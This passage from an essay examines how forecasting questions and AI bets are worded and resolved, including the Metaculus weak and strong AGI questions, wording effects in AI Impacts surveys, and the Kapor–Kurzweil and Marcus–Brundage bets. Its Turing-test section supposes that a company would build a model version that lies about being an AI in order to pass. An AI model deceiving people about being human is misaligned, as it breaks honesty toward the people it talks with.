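Manheim compares writing forecasting questions to accounting. American accounting standards rely mainly on detailed rules, and accountants find ways around them, so the rules keep growing. International standards rely more on principles such as consistency and full disclosure. Suppose a company ends its financial year on 18 December to leave out a big loss on the 23rd. This plainly violates the principles, but a rules-based system can forbid it only if it has a rule about when the year ends. Rules require their author to do most of the work in advance, while principles leave more of it to whoever applies them.

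Manheim thinks people prefer rules to principles when they don't trust the person who would apply the principles or when they need to know the decision beforehand. Drivers, for example, can better predict how police will enforce a speed limit than a ban on unsafe driving. Forecasters want rules for the same reason, while the people who pay for forecasts or read them want an answer to the question they had in mind. Manheim thinks platforms have worked hard on rules and left their principles unstated. He would sometimes prefer a criterion such as "the best published estimate" to a number from one named source, even though somebody may have to decide which estimate is best.

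Manheim accepts the common compromise of following intent only where the wording is ambiguous. Under that rule, the Senate question would still resolve to no, but the rule is less helpful for the question about the suit.

A forecaster who replied to Manheim thought that uncertainty about rulings does more harm than faithfulness to a question's purpose does good. The forecaster had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their view, changed the criteria of a US election market. They also doubted that flexible rulings could work beyond a small group of like-minded people. Manheim agreed that the harm from ambiguity can outweigh the gain in faithfulness, but thought that writing more rules in advance was not always the answer, especially for long-range questions.

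Strict rulings can surprise forecasters too. Gil describes a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, the department declined to comment on national security grounds, and Tradesports resolved the contract as "no". Its spokesman said traders were obliged to know the rules, but a trader who knew them could still fail to foresee that the department would not comment.

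Gil thinks that the traders bore most of the cost, and that people who wanted a forecast got a useful one because the traders had been predicting the missile. If the traders had foreseen the silence, they would have made money, but people would have learned little about North Korea from the price. The case for predictable rulings is strongest when strangers have bet on something due next month. For a question about 2045, strict wording offers less predictability than it seems to, because forecasters must guess which sources and institutions will still exist.

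### Metaculus's rules for authors

Metaculus leans towards rules and compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, authors should:

- define their terms without worrying about being pedantic, and leave graders little discretion;
- use figures that a reliable public source regularly publishes, and name a fallback in case it stops;
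- decide how edge cases resolve, and consider what the criteria would do if something unexpected happened;
- make the title match the criteria, which the Senate question did not;
- apply the clairvoyance test.

Metaculus also rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they judge it important enough. For the most important questions, it can appoint a person or group to decide the outcome. The limit saves staff time, but it favours questions about things that somebody else already measures.

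When a topic fails the clairvoyance test, the guidelines recommend replacing one vague question with several precise ones. For example, they replace the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power with questions about its rank by GDP, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. Graders can settle each of these quickly, but readers still have to decide what to conclude if the country loses first place in GDP while the dollar keeps its status.

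Under the rules, administrators can replace a defunct source with an equivalent one unless the question forbids it. They can also clarify a question that is already open, preferably soon after it opens. Administrators demand stronger evidence if someone first complains about the wording after a question has closed. They can correct a resolution later, but in tournaments this generally doesn't change the prizes (Metaculus, 2025).

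### How often questions fail

Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. This percentage gives a market that hardly anyone traded the same weight as the one on Zelensky's suit. It also measures how often people dispute a ruling, not how often the wording is bad.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured the quality of the questions more directly. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research and forecasting tools, and wanted a large supply of questions for testing AI forecasters. Their system used language models with web access to draft 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles. Other models then rated each draft on quality, ambiguity and whether a model could resolve it.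 The researchers kept only drafts with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro then resolved the questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 resolved the 131 on which they disagreed. To check the results, the company hired an expert forecaster to resolve a random sample of 100 questions by hand. The expert concluded that three should have been annulled because the required data were not available. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the named sources didn't publish the data for the other two. The system had made four mistakes, giving two wrong answers and answering two questions it should have annulled.

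From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. They began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, so *k* failures in *n* cases give an estimated rate of (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Three annulments therefore give 4/102, or 3.9%, and four mistakes give 5/102, or 4.9%.

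They compare the 3.9% with Metaculus's historical annulment rate of about 8%. But their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample doesn't rule out a rate as high as Metaculus's. The comparison also favours the automated system because its questions lasted at most about three months, while some on Metaculus run for decades, which gives sources far more time to disappear. In a separate check, outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions. They accepted 75%, rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and found the remaining 17% trivial or uninteresting.

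The automated resolver annulled too few questions. It annulled five of the 1,499, whereas the expert's rate of three in a hundred implies about 45. Forecasters would have been scored on most of the remaining 40 or so, even though those questions had no valid answer. Wrong resolutions also add noise to the scores. If two in a hundred were wrong, someone who always gave the true outcome a 95% probability would score about 0.018 worse on average, more than the 0.015 gap between the study's two best AI forecasters. However, the same errors affect every forecaster, so they should distort the ranking less than the scores.

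Even with AI help, checking took the expert an average of 13 minutes per question, close to Metaculus's limit, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. The expert checked only whether and how each question could be resolved. The question about the South China Sea could have passed that test, since anyone could establish that the coast guard officer had died.

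## The Metaculus questions on when general AI will arrive

Metaculus advises question writers to replace a vague topic with several precise questions, and it has done something similar with AGI. Two of its questions, both from 2020, define general AI as a single system that can pass four tests. Writers on AI often quote the median forecasts on these questions as the crowd's prediction of when AGI will arrive. Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, although AI systems could probably pass most of the tests by then.

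### What the questions require

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, opened the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), on 18 January 2020 under the username Anthony. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question's full text. The researcher Matthew Barnett wrote the stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), which opened on 23 August 2020. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* has a copy of its criteria from February 2026.

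| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner contest's silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust Winograd schema test | Average 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the full SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, with one attempt at each |
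| Acting in a world | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
| Who can do all this | A typical college-educated person, "easily" | At least some people |

Both questions also require a "unified" system. For the weaker one, the system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This rules out four specialised programs joined together.

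The weaker question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, or when a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them. If people disagree, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses vote. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes years later. Forecasters can therefore reasonably put some probability on dates that have already passed.

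Metaculus has changed both questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes the weaker question's four tests as the definition of "first AGI", the term then used in the question's title. Metaculus later changed the title to "weakly general AI" but kept the tests. The stronger question used to require at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects as well as the 90% average, but the copy from February 2026 requires only the average.

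### The weaker question's tests

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the weaker question's four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The inventor Hugh Loebner funded a yearly contest of this kind and offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that could fool the judges in text alone. Referring to the prize spared Aguirre from designing a test. But nobody ever won the silver medal, and the last contest was in 2019, the year before the question opened.

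The best substitute is a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Their judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a model at the same time, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Whether this would have won Loebner's medal is a matter of opinion, since his judges usually had longer. An ordinary chatbot would do worse for reasons unrelated to ability, because a judge could ask it how to make a chemical weapon and recognise the standard refusal, or ask whether it is an AI. A company that wanted to pass the test would have to prepare a version that lies about being an AI.

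Winograd schemas are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Researchers hoped that a program would need common sense to answer them. Mollick overrated GPT-3, whose developers reported just under 90% on the original set and 78% on WinoGrande, the larger and harder version suggested in the question. Google's PaLM 2 reached 90.9% on WinoGrande in 2023. Current models would very probably pass too, but developers have little reason to report a score on a test this old.

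The SAT is an American college entrance exam, and a score of 600 in mathematics was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. But the question also requires a system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams, so that it can't pass by memorising them. Developers don't publish their full training data, and the web is full of old exams and practice papers, so a leading model has very probably been trained on more than ten. To be sure of meeting the limit, a company would have to filter its data and train a new model, which would be very expensive and wouldn't make the model more useful to customers.

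By 2026 the limit no longer served much purpose. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A system that can do this doesn't need to have memorised school exams to pass them. Aguirre's committee could follow the intent and count the test as passed, but under the compromise Manheim accepts, graders follow the wording when it is clear, as it is here.

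Montezuma's Revenge was a sensible choice in 2020 because it is hard to learn by trial and error. The player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, and the DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games in 2015 scored zero on it. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on this game and 56 others in 2020, but it needed billions of frames of practice. At 60 frames a second, the 100-hour limit is 21.6 million frames, so even one billion frames is 46 times the limit.

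whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes trying games on Operator, OpenAI's early agent for using a computer, which struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The tester thought the Metaculus question had been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and that only the video game criterion was keeping it open.

Newer models are much better at unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals players must discover for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with a standard setup that let it keep notes. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, according to AGI Society, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. These results make it plausible that a 2026 model could learn Montezuma's Revenge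 within the limit, but the Atari game also requires well-timed jumps. Graders would have to decide whether the program may pause the game to think, and whether a model that has read a walkthrough has "learned" the game.

### The stronger question's tests

In the stronger question's Turing test, judges are told to identify the machine and have two hours to do it. That gives them time to check whether the system remembers what it said earlier, and to send it recordings and pictures. Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations show little about how a model would do in this test. Under the criteria, a system must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. Such a test wouldn't be very expensive, since 30 judges and 30 human participants would spend a total of 120 hours on it.

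The exam questions come from a 2020 dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU, whose subjects range from law to virology. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts, each answering in their own field, would average about 89.8%. It is therefore doubtful that any one person could reach 90%, although, according to the question, its tests are "completable by at least some humans". OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3% in 2024. Errors in the dataset made the old requirement of 75% in every subject harder to meet. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the questions in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A system could therefore have failed despite knowing the subject well, or passed by memorising the faulty answer key.

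APPS is a set of programming problems from 2021. The best model in the original paper solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems, so a score of 90% seemed far away. Models that now complete long software projects should be able to solve most of these problems. But some of the benchmark's tests are faulty and may reject correct programs, and developers have moved on to harder benchmarks.

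The model car tests whether the system can handle small parts and follow a long set of instructions. It is probably the test that 2026 systems are furthest from passing, and it requires hardware that most AI companies don't make. The kit is also ageing, and the link in the criteria leads to a copy of the publisher's assembly guides archived in January 2025. The question allows an "equivalent" task, which helps if the kit becomes unavailable, but a robotics company would probably rather show its robot folding laundry or packing boxes, and someone would then have to decide whether that was equivalent.

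### Tests that nobody has a reason to run

Most of these tests fell out of use because AI got better. Once models score above 90%, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, so developers stop reporting it. A question that depends on an old benchmark can therefore become harder to resolve as AI improves.

The requirement for a unified system makes this worse, because results for different models can't be combined. Mollick's tally credits three models with one test each. A newer model could probably pass all three, but someone would have to show it. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had tried Astra on several of them. For the Turing test, the comparison had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's abilities. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's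 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and Astra only formalised and verified it.

It is also unclear what counts as one system. An AI agent in 2026 could write a separate program, train it to play Montezuma's Revenge and then report on its progress. The agent could explain what was happening, as the definition requires, but it would have produced the kind of specialised program the definition was meant to exclude.

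Developers could avoid most of the testing by making the "confident credible statement" that the weaker question accepts. But they would have to vouch for the number of SAT exams in their training data and say that their product can pass for a human. They would gain little from this. The executives who announced AGI in September 2026 didn't refer to any test.

Requiring all four tests also lowers the odds more than people may realise. Metaculus ran separate questions on two of them. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed at 60%, and *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* closed at 70%. Had both forecasts been about the same system and date, the chance of passing both tests would have been 42% if the results were independent, and at most 60% however closely they were related. The weaker question adds two more tests and the limit on training data.

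### Six years of forecasts

In early 2020 the weaker question's median was around 2051. In February 2021 Astral Codex Ten put it at 2036, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* later put it at January 2026. The table shows later changes.

| Date of the forecast | Weaker question, median | Months away | Stronger question, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
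| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 | |
| February 2025 | | | 4 April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 to 13 | 8 November 2030 |

The December 2024 figure comes from the Metaculus page *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the July 2025 figure comes from a later copy of the same page. In June 2026, when about 1,700 people had made forecasts, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from November 2026 to March 2032. In Metaculus's latest figures, it runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for the weaker question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stronger one.

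From December 2024 to June 2026 the weaker question's median stayed about two years away, although AI improved a great deal in that time. One would expect this if forecasters thought that capable systems existed, or soon would, and were mainly waiting for someone to document that one had passed. If the chance of that happening is the same every year, *h*, then the median is two years away when (1 − *h*)² = 0.5, which makes *h* about 29%. After a year without a documented pass, the median is still two years away. This model puts a quarter of the probability within the next 10 months and three quarters within four years, which is fairly close to the actual December 2024 figures of about nine months and just under five years.

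But the stronger question's median also moved later, by more than three years, between February and October 2025. People may simply have become more pessimistic about AI that year. In the second half of 2026, both medians moved earlier, the weaker question's by nearly ten months and the stronger question's by more than two years.

### The headline or the fine print

Forecasters who go by a question's detailed resolution criteria can give very different dates from those who go by its title. An AI could pass all the weaker question's tests and still be unable to do an office job, because each test consists of short tasks. An AI could also do most office jobs and fail the stronger question because it can't build a model car. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market on Manifold, gave a 76% chance that the stronger question would resolve before the market's author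 would feel comfortable calling the system AGI.

Some evidence suggests that people read the criteria. Metaculus scores forecasts on the criteria, and its regular forecasters are used to looking for places where a question's wording differs from its purpose. One trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market that referred to the Metaculus question, explained a bet on "no" by citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

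A related forecast also makes more sense if forecasters read the criteria. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer is 28. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the stronger question. Taken literally, these medians put superintelligence before an AI that meets the stronger question's criteria, which include answering exam questions and building a model car. This could be reasonable if forecasters expect a long wait for someone to run the robot test. But adding medians is only a rough check, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the stronger question.

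On the other side, the scoring incentive is small because the questions may take a long time to resolve. The weaker question can stay open until 2200. Metaculus also lets users list "key factors" that could change the date. The eight that Longterm Wiki shows for the stronger question include regulation, a war over Taiwan and a collapse in funding for AI companies, but none mentions a Turing test or a robot. This is limited evidence, since a war could also delay a model-building robot.

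The limit on SAT exams is better evidence that many forecasters don't read the criteria literally. Someone who applied the limit strictly should expect the weaker question to stay open for a long time, since no company has a reason to train a model that meets it. A median only about a year away suggests that many forecasters either overlook the limit or expect the graders to waive it. Those who expect a waiver are forecasting what Aguirre and two experts will decide, and the published median doesn't show how many forecasters are doing this.

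Changing the title from AGI to "weakly general AI" could have helped to show whether people were answering the title or the tests, because the tests stayed the same. If the median had moved sharply within a few days, with no major AI news, that would have been good evidence that people were answering the title.

### Two wordings in one survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did test the effect of wording in an older series of surveys. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation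 better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, the researchers told people to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

The two definitions are nearly equivalent. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it decades later:

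| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The surveyors got these dates by asking each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. They assigned the wordings at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap in 2023 was much smaller for a 10% chance, which the averaged curves put at 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation.

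The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a difficult example in mind when they answered. People asked about "every task" may have thought of AI in general. The surveys can't separate the effect of these earlier questions from the effect of the definition.

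Even a smaller change in the question affected the forecasts. Respondents who were asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence by a particular year gave answers that implied later dates than those who were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%.

The newest of the three surveys took place in October 2023, before reasoning models and agents changed many people's expectations. Its forecasts are now out of date, though its result about wording may still hold. Metaculus could run a similar experiment by showing half of its new forecasters the usual title and the other half a neutral one, such as "When will one AI system pass these four tests?", with identical criteria underneath.

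## Bets on human-level AI

Forecasters on Metaculus have to accept a question's resolution criteria, but two people who bet against each other can negotiate theirs. Each has a reason to look for wording that would let the other win unfairly. Some bettors settle most of the wording at the start, while others leave it until the deadline, when both know which interpretation they need to win.

### Kapor against Kurzweil

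In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*) goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

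Turing never specified how long the conversations should last or who should judge them. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives rules for both:

- A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone, and those two choose a third member with a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses.
- The committee uses "its best judgment" to pick three judges and three human foils, who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
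- Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories.
- At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The computer has to meet both thresholds, and even a perfect imitator would often miss the ranking threshold. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the foils and ranked everyone at random, it would meet that threshold 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time. A session consists of at least three trials, but no rule sets how many the computer must pass. On the ranking alone, a perfect imitator would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time and all three only 18% of the time. The committee can set that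 number when it writes the detailed procedures, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

The definition of "human" may also cause trouble. It excludes anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, for example through the use of an external computer. This sensibly stops a foil from getting help during the test, but a strict reader in 2029 could use it to exclude almost anyone who works with AI. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule that proves unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence.

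Published claims that a program has passed the Turing test don't settle the bet, because only a test run by this committee counts. The published tests have also been much easier. In Jones and Bergen's test, for example, each judge had only five minutes and compared GPT-4.5 with only one person. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, made headlines by fooling a third of its judges. Kurzweil could have claimed victory, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript, found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

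One advantage of the bet over the Metaculus questions on general AI is that its rules provide for a final test in 2029 whether or not any company wants one. This may partly explain the gap between two forecasts from September 2025. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules. Forecasters on a separate question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, had a median date of April 2029, which implies only a somewhat better than even chance by the end of that year. The questions also differed in their criteria and forecasters, so the gap may have other causes.

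### Marcus against Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose a list of tasks instead of a single test. Their terms, published on 30 December 2024 in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set a pass mark of eight tasks out of ten. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. (Both have promised to donate their full amount whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity.)

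At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning to consider the bet fair. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning in January 2025.

| Task | What people can check | What needs a judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, summarise it without spoilers and know when to laugh | Invented plot points | Whether it understood the jokes and motives |
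| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Invented plot points | Whether the interpretations are sound |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality | Claims without a reliable source | Whether they are engaging |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Time taken, puzzles solved | Which games to try |
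| Write persuasive legal briefs | Invented cases | Whether they persuade |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Length, failed tests | How much testing is enough |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction | Very little | The caliber |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Very little | The caliber |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Whether the result holds up | The caliber, and whether it shifts a paradigm |
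| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form software can check | Whether the software accepts them | Whether the formal version states the same theorem |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must also involve "little or no" human help, which is another matter for a judge.

The proof task has the clearest criteria because it was amended. The original wording covered "arbitrary" proofs, which could have included papers that rest on thousands of pages of earlier work. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to papers whose background is already in formal libraries or can be added with limited extra reading. The AI must convert 20 such papers from different areas, all correctly. This is strict, since a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would still fail the test 64% of the time. The legal task is partly clear-cut because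 anyone can look up a cited case. "Bug-free" is hard to verify because testing can reveal bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet. The judges are to consider whether each task was feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had tried it. This avoids the problem Metaculus has with Montezuma's Revenge, but the judges may have to estimate how well an untried project would have gone. They must also decide how much a system may be tailored to a task, since the terms allow some tailoring but rule out ten completely separate systems.

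### The count in late 2026

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. According to an unsourced news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, Marcus credited Astra with one or two of them after Huang's announcement. Brundage doesn't appear to have published his own count in 2026.

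Zero is probably too low under the bet's feasibility rule. Astra formalised a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, and in November AI systems produced a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports. Nobody seems to have run the 20-paper test, but it now looks feasible. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are also good evidence that AI can do the video game task, although "almost any" game includes ones that need fast reactions.

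The Riemann proof might also count as a Nobel-caliber discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as a science. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so it is debatable whether the proof is "paradigm-shifting." As for human help, VentureBeat says researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, but it is describing the recent results as a group.

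### What a pass mark can absorb

If a bet requires only some of the tasks on a list to succeed, a badly worded task matters only when the other results are close to the required number. For example, if eight of ten tasks must succeed, one disputed task decides the bet only if exactly seven of the other nine succeed. Suppose each task independently has an 80% chance of success. The chance of reaching eight is then 68%, and it falls to 44% if a drafting mistake makes one task impossible. If all ten tasks must succeed, the same mistake reduces the chance from 11% to zero. The limit on SAT exams could likewise make it impossible for Metaculus's question on weakly general AI to resolve positively.

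The writer Freddie deBoer has offered a bet that he wins only if all of a series of economic conditions hold in February 2029. One is that no occupational category in the US labour statistics has lost half its jobs. *zeshen's Shortform* sided with deBoer on everything else but pointed out that some categories are so small that one could well shrink by half anyway. DeBoer could therefore be right about the economy and still lose the bet because of a minor occupation.

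Brundage needs AI to do eight of the tasks on his and Marcus's list, but three of the ten depend on the word "caliber". He therefore cannot win without a favourable ruling on at least one of these three, which are among the vaguest. AI is also likely to succeed or fail at books and screenplays together, since both require long, original storytelling. In the example above, if two tasks were impossible, the chance of reaching eight would fall to 17%.

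Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought Brundage had been too easy on Marcus. In a comment reproduced on the wiki page *Miles Brundage*, he worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but not quite write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. The pass mark gives some protection, because failing at books alone wouldn't lose the bet. But if AI also fails at screenplays, it has to succeed at every remaining task, including the bug-free code.

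In an earlier offer, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) listed five tasks, none requiring prize-winning work, and set the threshold at three. In January 2025, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that at least three of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. The later deadline accounts for some of the difference from Brundage's 17%, but so do the easier tasks and the lower threshold.

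A low threshold has the opposite weakness, because the easiest tasks decide the result. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet that two sceptics of fast progress would lose if any two listed events happened by the end of 2025. The events included high scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks and a robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher, so the sceptics could lose on benchmark scores alone.

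People have also treated the Marcus–Brundage list as a requirement for AGI, which it wasn't designed to be. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that fewer would show AGI hadn't arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a practical version of matching "a well-educated adult", though very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence.

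A written list does stop people from changing the test afterwards. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of critics who promise to reconsider when AI reaches some milestone and then name another once it does. But the list can leave out what turns out to matter. None of the ten tasks is specifically about original mathematics, yet Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have seen an AI solution to a Clay Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes, including the Riemann hypothesis) as a reason to panic.

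### Dickens against Shlegeris

In 2016 Michael Dickens, who writes about effective charity, and Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, bet on the future of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. The proposition was that by the end of 2021 a restaurant "regularly sells" an item made primarily of a cultured animal product for less than $100. Gil describes how it was unclear, as the deadline approached, how the bet should resolve.

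The facts were fairly simple. On 19 December 2020 a private members' club in Singapore began selling chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured, for about $17. By October 2021 it had stopped because of production delays, though it hoped to resume, according to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*. The price and the share of cultured meat met the terms easily. The dispute was about the ordinary words:

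- Is a members' club a "restaurant"? The company SuperMeat also had a test kitchen that served cultured meat, which raised the same problem.
- Does a restaurant "sell" food that it gives away, as the test kitchen did at first?
- How many months of sales are "regular"?
- Does "by the end of 2021" cover any earlier period, or must the sales still be going on in December?

The Metaculus question *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* resolved yes, but its title mentions only serving the meat, so the resolution doesn't settle what "regularly sells" meant in Dickens and Shlegeris's bet. They eventually had an arbiter define the terms further and rule. Even afterwards, the arbiter wasn't certain the ruling was correct.

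| | Kapor–Kurzweil | Marcus–Brundage | Dickens–Shlegeris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed in advance | Format and length of the interviews, both thresholds, how to fill the committee | Ten tasks, the mark of eight, a rough cost limit | Deadline, maximum price, "primarily" cultured |
| Who decides | Three judges appointed by the committee | A panel both men accept | An arbiter found after the problem arose |
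| Still arguable | How many trials the computer must pass, who counts as human | Prize "caliber", the feasibility of untried tasks | "Regularly", "sells", "restaurant" and "by" |

Marcus and Brundage's terms are more detailed than Dickens and Shlegeris's, but they include no procedure for when the bettors can't agree on judges. Each bettor has a reason to reject any candidate whose reading of "caliber", strict or lenient, would make him more likely to lose. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided that deadlock in 2002 by giving the Long Now Foundation the power to fill the third seat.

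## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

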